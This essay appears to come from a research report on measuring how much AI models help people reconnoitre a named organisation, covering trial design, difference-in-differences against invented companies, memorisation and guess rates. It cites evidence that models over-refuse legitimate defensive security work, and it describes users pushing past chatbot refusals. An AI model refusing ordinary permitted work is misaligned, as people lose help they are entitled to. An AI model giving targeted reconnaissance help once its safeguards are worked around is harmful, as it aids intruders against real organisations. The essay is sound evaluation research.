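The short time limit probably favoured the AI group. The articles were also about an event rather than an organisation, and participants didn't have to find them. Still, the design would work well for reconnaissance if each group received the same saved web pages about a consenting organisation.

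The main outcome should be the number of different true facts each person reports within a fixed time, with the organisation checking which are true. The trial should also count false statements and include the time people spend checking them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows why checking matters, using a small trial in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers. AI made them faster, but without a verified set of correct results, the trial couldn't establish whether their work was right.

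Counting facts would also get more information from each participant than a single pass or fail. Suppose people without a model find 9 facts on average and people with one find 12, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference would require about 44 people per group, less than half the number in the pass-or-fail example. The trial would still need to cover several organisations.

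A quiz would be a poor substitute for a controlled trial. Palmieri and colleagues describe a benchmark on which GPT-4o answered 91 per cent of multiple-choice security questions correctly, compared with an average of 72 per cent for human experts. In another test, based on analysts' real work, no model did acceptably on complex profiles of attackers or on report quality.

Researchers might also want to know how much a model adds after a person has done the research alone. Gupta and colleagues had some participants write a plan without a model on one day and revise it with a model on the next. But no group revised its plans without a model, so part of any improvement could have come from the extra day. A reconnaissance trial would need a group that spent the second day searching without a model.

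### How refusals affect the result

A trial that uses a released chatbot measures how much help people can get from that product despite its refusals. The underlying model may be capable of more. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40 per cent of those, or about one in five of all participants with AI, needed three or more follow-ups.

Suppose a model without refusals raises the share of people who identify Quillmere's booking supplier from 20 to 60 per cent, an uplift of 40 points. The released version refuses to help a quarter of users. If those users do as well as people without a model, the overall success rate is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 per cent, and uplift falls to 30 points. If they all fail because they spend too long arguing with the model, the success rate is 45 per cent and uplift falls to 25 points.

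Researchers can't estimate the uplift lost to refusals by comparing people who were refused with people who weren't. Those who got further may have asked more explicit questions and so been refused more often, which would make refusals look helpful.

The effect of refusals varies a lot between studies. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. When Gupta and colleagues tested a model before release, they found material uplift in one domain, radiological attacks. After Amazon added training and filters against this kind of misuse, the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat test.

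Refusals can even change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing many more requests after an update while the team was preparing a cyber security study. Participants who started later would effectively have used a different product.

Reconnaissance may trigger fewer refusals than the attacks in RAND's trial, because many of its questions are ordinary. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, updated in October 2026, reports that every US developer it tested now restricts models from carrying out attacks by themselves, but that models that refuse may still help find software flaws. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues studied 2,390 examples from a student cyber defence competition and found that models also tend to refuse legitimate defensive work when the request resembles an attack. A reconnaissance trial that told participants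 to describe themselves as intruders could therefore measure less uplift than one that let them ask plain questions about a company.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing benchmarks mostly measure how well agents attack and neglect when they should refuse. A trial could measure both how much a model helps and how much refusals reduce that help by randomly assigning people to no model, the released product, or the same model with its refusals turned off. Results for the released product would be the better guide to casual misuse, while results without refusals would be closer to what a determined intruder could achieve by switching to an uncensored model of similar ability.

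## How can help with a particular target be told apart from general attack knowledge?

The most direct method is to have people study both real and invented organisations, with and without a model, and see whether the model helps more when the organisation is real. Researchers have used parts of this comparison, mostly in studies of finance and privacy, but nobody appears to have published a full version for reconnaissance against named organisations.

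### The four-way comparison

Suppose Quillmere Ferries is a real company that has agreed to a test, and researchers invent a second ferry company to match it. Each company has 20 facts for an outsider to find and a similar set of saved web pages. Different people of similar skill study each company, half of them with a model, and on average they find the following:

| | Without a model | With a model | Gain |
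|---|---|---|---|
| Real company | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 points |
| Invented company | 7 of 20 (35%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 points |

The model can't have learned anything about the invented company in training, so it gained those 15 points in ways that would work on any company, such as faster reading. The rest of the gain on the real company is the estimate of target-specific uplift:

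Target-specific uplift = (real with model − real without) − (invented with model − invented without)

= (60 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 5 points

This calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, needs both subtractions. Researchers who studied Quillmere alone might attribute all 20 points to the model's information about the company. Comparing only the two results with a model would give a difference of 10 points, although people already did 5 points better on the real company without one.

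The estimate leaves out some target-specific help. If the model can search the saved pages about both companies, the facts it retrieves raise recall for both, and the two gains largely cancel out. The 5 points therefore mostly reflect what the model remembered about Quillmere, and researchers need a further comparison to measure how much retrieval helped.

The term is also easy to confuse with "target uplift", which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses for attackers moving on to larger victims with the help of AI.

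*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published example of the real-and-invented half. It uses two versions of more than 6,000 linked documents, one with real names and one with invented names. The replacements were consistent, so if Toronto became Metrovale, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The facts kept the same structure, and every question was equally hard to reason through in both versions.

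Six models answered 1,200 questions that each required several facts. Without any documents, they scored about 20 out of 100 on the real version and close to zero on the invented one. In a second task, models had to follow links from one page to another. When they could see only the links, their success rate was about 20 to 30 percentage points higher with real names than with invented ones. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how much a model adds to a person's own research.

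### When the two kinds of target aren't equally easy

The calculation assumes that general help alone would have raised recall by the same amount for the real and invented companies. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, call this kind of condition "parallel trends" and show that it is weaker than requiring the two groups to be alike. The companies don't have to be equally easy to research, so the difference between 40 and 35 per cent at the start isn't a problem in itself.

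Famous firms can easily violate even the weaker condition. Suppose people find 90 per cent of the facts about a well-documented bank without a model and 96 per cent with one. The gain is only 6 points because there was very little left to find. Subtracting the 15-point gain on the invented company gives −9 points, which wrongly suggests that the model's knowledge of the bank made it less helpful. Researchers could invent an equally well-documented bank, but they would struggle to imitate decades of press coverage.

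Shah and colleagues found that fame also affects how often a model is wrong. For Llama 3 70B, a tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct revenue figure by about 2.7 and the odds of a wrong one by about 1.2.

The answer can also depend on whether researchers compare absolute or relative gains. If a model raises recall from 40 to 60 per cent for the real company and from 30 to 45 per cent for the invented one, the gap between the two gains is again 5 points. But recall rose by half in both cases, so comparing relative gains would show no target-specific uplift. Publishing all four figures lets readers make both comparisons.

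The estimate is also less certain than an ordinary comparison, because it combines the errors of four averages. If each average has an independent standard error of 3 points, the estimate's standard error is √(4 × 3²) = 6 points, so an estimate of 5 points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −7 to 17. The trial would need about eleven times as many participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 5-point effect. Using closely matched pairs of companies could reduce that number, but a small trial will probably still be inconclusive.

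### Memory or retrieval

Researchers can separate memory from retrieval by testing the same model with and without web access. In the profiling study by Chen and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o got facts right only when it could search.

The subtraction is harder to interpret when the model remembers some of the facts. Suppose it can name 4 of 20 facts about Quillmere from memory and 12 with search. The difference is 8, but search may have found 10 facts, including 2 that the model already knew. Search then accounts for 8 facts and memory for 4 if the shared facts are credited to memory, or 10 and 2 if they are credited to search.

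A model with web access may also find a page partly because its memory guided the search. Gu and colleagues checked how often models mentioned information they hadn't yet seen on any page, such as which country a city was in. When the models were given real names and could see only links, at least one such mention appeared in 48 per cent of GPT-5 mini's steps and 60 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. When the models could read whole pages, the figures fell to 35 and 15 per cent.

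### Before and after the training cutoff

A model's training data doesn't include changes that happened after the data was collected. If, with web access turned off, the model is much more accurate about older facts than newer ones, memorised training data is a likely explanation.

However, models' accuracy varies even for facts from before the cutoff. Shah and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B gave the correct revenue for 54 per cent of companies in 2017 but only 6 per cent in 1995. All four of the main models they tested were also less accurate for 2021 and 2022 than for the preceding three years. Accuracy may therefore start to fall well before the cutoff, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison hard to interpret. With web access, newer facts may also be harder to find because fewer pages mention them.

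A wrong answer can sometimes be good evidence that a model remembers something about the target. If a model without web access names an obscure supplier that Quillmere dropped last year, it probably learned the name in training rather than guessed it, even though the answer would mislead an intruder.

### Named or unnamed

Researchers can also give a model the same documents with and without the organisation's name. Finance researchers often do this because a model that recognises a company may draw on training data that covers what happened to its share price. They have found several ways the comparison can mislead.

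Seeing a company's name can make a model perform worse. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company and simulated trades based on its answers. For headlines from the model's training period, the trades made more money when the names were hidden, especially for larger companies. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to distraction, in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the headline. A model could therefore know a lot about an organisation and still gain nothing from seeing its name.

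Hiding names can also remove useful context. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used transcripts of company conference calls from after the model's cutoff, so the model was unlikely to have memorised what happened next. It still predicted credit-rating downgrades better from the original transcripts than from anonymised ones, which lacked details such as numbers as well as names. In the paper's example, laying off 10,000 employees may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer but a good one at a profitable technology company. For reconnaissance, help that comes from background knowledge of the named company should count as target-specific, but a drop in performance caused by deleting numbers should not.

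A model may also recognise an organisation without being given its name. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes earlier work in which neither hiding names nor telling models to ignore later events stopped them from recalling economic and financial figures.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, had more success disguising companies in Chinese share-price data. They asked ten models to identify the companies, and the best model's first guess was right at most 3 per cent of the time. But the models saw mainly numbers, and a page about Quillmere would be much harder to disguise because its routes and ships could identify it.

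Zhu and colleagues also varied the information and tools the model had. When Step-3.5-Flash had only a list of companies and its own account details, it traded shares if the names and dates were real but not if they were hidden. With research tools, its median return was −2.11 per cent with real names and dates and −1.83 per cent without. Real names and dates affected its decisions, but there is no sign that they improved its returns. A reconnaissance study should likewise score whether the answers are true, because a model may write much more about a company it recognises without being more accurate.

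### Counterfactual memorisation

The ideal test of memory would train the same model twice, once with the pages about Quillmere and once without them. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define a measure based on this idea:

Counterfactual memorisation of a text = average performance of models trained with the text − average performance of models trained without it

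"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. Each document's score was the difference between the two groups in the share of its tokens they predicted correctly. One old news report in capital letters scored 0.65, a large difference. Stock-market articles written from a template scored about 0.04, because models could learn the wording from other articles.

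Like the invented company, the models trained without a text show what general patterns alone can achieve. But Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of individual documents, and an intruder cares about facts, which may appear in many documents. If 200 articles name a bank's cloud provider, leaving one out of training would hardly change the model's answers, so that article could score close to zero even if the model reliably names the provider. To measure knowledge of the provider, researchers would have to leave out every page that identifies it.

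Retraining a large commercial model for each fact would be too expensive. Lesci and colleagues avoid retraining by using saved versions of a model from different points in one training run. They compare how much the model's predictions improve on text it has just trained on and on text it never trains on. Their method needs access to the saved versions and the training data, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

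A cheaper method, from Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compares two probabilities within a single model:

Ratio = probability of the words after their original passage ÷ average probability of the words after other passages

Suppose a model gives a product's name a 30 per cent chance after a passage about Quillmere and a 25 per cent chance after unrelated passages. The ratio is 1.2, so the name is probably common. If the chance after unrelated passages were 0.01 per cent, the ratio would be 3,000, which would be much stronger evidence that the model linked the product to that passage.

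In a test on 50 examples, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. Tiwari and colleagues then applied their method to large Llama and OPT models. They found that 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences an earlier definition would label memorised could simply be common text. Published memorisation rates may therefore greatly overstate how many specific facts a model has learned.

### Memorisation and association

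A model may store a fact without being able to connect it to the right organisation. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) uses the term memorisation when a model can produce a detail if prompted with text from its training data. It uses association when the model can do so from a prompt that an outsider could write, usually one containing the owner's name. An intruder who starts with the name Quillmere needs association. The OLMo disclosure rates from Rabin and colleagues are closer to a measure of memorisation, because the deliberate tests prompted the model with code from its training data.

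Huang and colleagues tested 3,238 email addresses that had appeared in a model's training data. They left out addresses at Enron, the company most of the emails came from, because these followed an obvious pattern. The largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, produced these results:

| What the model received | Correct addresses |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens of the original text | 8.80% |
| Owner's name, best prompt | 1.24% |
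| Owner's name, best prompt, addresses absent from the training data | 0.19% |

The last row is a control, and it suggests that about 1 percentage point of the 1.24 per cent came from training on the addresses and that the model could have guessed the rest. The best prompt also imitated a format common in the training data, and the other three prompts that gave only a name each got at most 0.03 per cent right.

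Memorisation and association overlap, because a model can't connect a name to a detail it never learned. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) therefore doesn't try to remove memorisation from its tests of association. The overlap matters little for reconnaissance, as long as researchers start with what an intruder would know and check how often a guess would succeed.

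### The guess rate

Suppose a model names the same cloud provider for 20 companies and is right about 12 of them. If 60 per cent of such companies use that provider, anyone who named it every time would expect to be right about 12, so the answers show no knowledge of the individual companies.

A binomial test gives the probability of scoring at least as well by guessing. With a guess rate of 60 per cent, the results would be:

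| Correct answers out of 20 | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|
| 12 | 60% |
| 15 | 13% |
| 17 | 1.6% |

A model that was right about 15 companies might know something, but 20 companies are too few to show it. A standard way to express the size of the advantage is the share of the gap between guessing and a perfect score that the model has closed:

(15/20 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, or about 38 per cent

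The guess rate also depends on what the guesser knows. If 60 per cent of all companies use the provider but 75 per cent of transport companies do, 15 correct answers about 20 ferry companies are no better than someone who knows the industry would get by guessing. Researchers should therefore calculate the rate among companies of a similar size, industry and country.

Privacy researchers have faced the same problem. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) examined methods for inferring a hidden detail about a person from a model trained on their record. Always guessing the most common answer did better than three of the published methods in three of four settings.

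In the email study, giving the model the right domain and five examples from it raised its success rate to 37 per cent. But Huang and colleagues found that a simple rule based on common address formats was right 47 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues also found that models could produce contact details absent from their training data if the prompt contained strong enough clues. In the few cases where models produced a phone number from a person's other details, its digits were already in the email address in the prompt.

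Guessing can distort the four-way comparison too. If researchers give the invented company unusual products, ordinary guesses will be right about Quillmere and wrong about the invented company, and the difference will look like specific knowledge of Quillmere. To avoid this, popular products should be as common across a set of invented companies as they are among real ones.

### Precision, freshness and confirmation

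A model can score very differently on recall and precision. *LEGION* (2026) tests agents that investigate attacks on invented companies. In a multi-agent system, Claude Opus 4.7 found 99 per cent of the technical traces of an attack (recall), but only 40 per cent of the traces it reported were correct (precision). With a more direct design, its recall was 82 per cent and its precision 56 per cent.

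Researchers can run the four-way calculation on precision as well. Suppose a model lowers precision from 90 to 75 per cent for Quillmere and from 90 to 85 per cent for the invented company:

(75 − 90) − (85 − 90) = −10 points

The model would then have added 5 points of target-specific recall at a cost of 10 points of precision.

Scoring must also account for when a fact was true. An invented company stays the same throughout a test, so only the real company's facts can go out of date. In the first example, each of the 20 facts is worth 5 points of recall. If one fact counted as recalled with the model was a supplier that Quillmere dropped last year, recall with the model was really 55 per cent, and target-specific uplift falls to (55 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 0.

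Checking answers against the web wouldn't reliably catch the mistake, because the model may have learned the supplier's name from the same old pages. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *The Era by Eon Benchmark* by generating all the records of a fictional company and calculating every correct answer from them. For Quillmere, researchers would need a list of facts from its staff. The people who mark the reports shouldn't know which ones came from participants with a model, a precaution that Gupta and colleagues took.

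Studies that report many results need stricter statistical tests. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5 per cent threshold, one false positive is expected even if there are no real differences. Accuracy on the fictional company ranged from 42 to 77 per cent, but only 3 of 36 pairwise differences remained statistically significant after Gruenbaum and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

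### General skill makes specific facts more useful

One objection to the subtraction is that general and specific help may not simply add up. The name of Quillmere's security product is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the product does. Advice about studying suppliers may be equally useless to someone who can't name any of Quillmere's suppliers.

The results from Gu and colleagues support the objection. Letting GPT-5 mini search the documents once improved its answers in both versions, but more in the real one, so the gap between them grew by 4.0 points. When it could alternate between searching and reasoning, the gap was 5.2 points smaller than with no documents. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gap grew by 1.3 points with a single search and shrank by 10.3 points with alternating search and reasoning. Each of these changes is a four-way comparison that adds search instead of the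 model. Each model's memory was the same throughout, so the value of what it remembered must have depended on how it searched.

The calculation measures how much more the model helps because the target is real, so it doesn't require target-specific help and general attack help to be independent. Any benefit from combining general skill with specific facts belongs in that figure, since it would disappear if the company were fictional.

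This argument supports the 5-point gain for the people and model tested, but it doesn't show that the model would add 5 points for anyone else. An expert might make more use of a remembered product name than a novice would, or might have found it without the model. Researchers can check for such differences by reporting results separately by skill level, as RAND did in its trial of novices and more technical participants.

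If someone needs to divide the total between the kinds of help, a standard method is the Shapley value, which averages what each kind adds over every order in which they could be given. Suppose people find 40 per cent of the facts without help, 50 per cent with general advice, 44 per cent with a few specific facts, and 60 per cent with both.

| | Added if it comes first | Added if it comes second | Average |
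|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 10 points | 16 points | 13 points |
| Specific facts | 4 points | 10 points | 7 points |

The averages add up to the full 20 points. Wu and colleagues used this method to divide the accuracy lost through anonymisation. They attributed about 41 per cent to the model choosing different evidence and the rest to it reading the same evidence differently. The division is only a convention, though, because it gives every order equal weight. The method also requires an extra group of people who receive specific facts without general advice.

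### What existing studies have combined

Several studies have used two or more of these comparisons, but each leaves out something that a reconnaissance study would need.

| Study | Comparisons | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Real and invented names, with and without documents | People, and facts about organisations' systems |
| Zhu and colleagues | Names and dates shown or hidden, memory and research tools | People, and facts to check |
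| Wu and colleagues | Names shown or hidden, before and after the cutoff | People, and web search |
| Chen and colleagues | With and without search, models and human experts | Organisations, and people using a model |
| RAND's trial | People with and without a model | Real organisations |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | None, since every target is invented | Real organisations, and people without a model |

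Zhu and colleagues come closest to combining the comparisons for named companies. But they measured investment returns, which depend heavily on the market and don't show whether the model knew anything true about a company.

Because many studies of AI and open-source intelligence use private data, Palmieri and colleagues call for a public set of tests that has verified answers and measures analysts' work with and without AI. These tests would provide a much better baseline, but they would still mix knowledge of specific targets with general skill unless they included invented or unnamed organisations.

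AI developers may have run a fuller comparison privately. Anyone who wants to publish one will probably find the list of confirmed facts hardest to obtain, because an organisation would have to write down exactly what an intruder would like to know.
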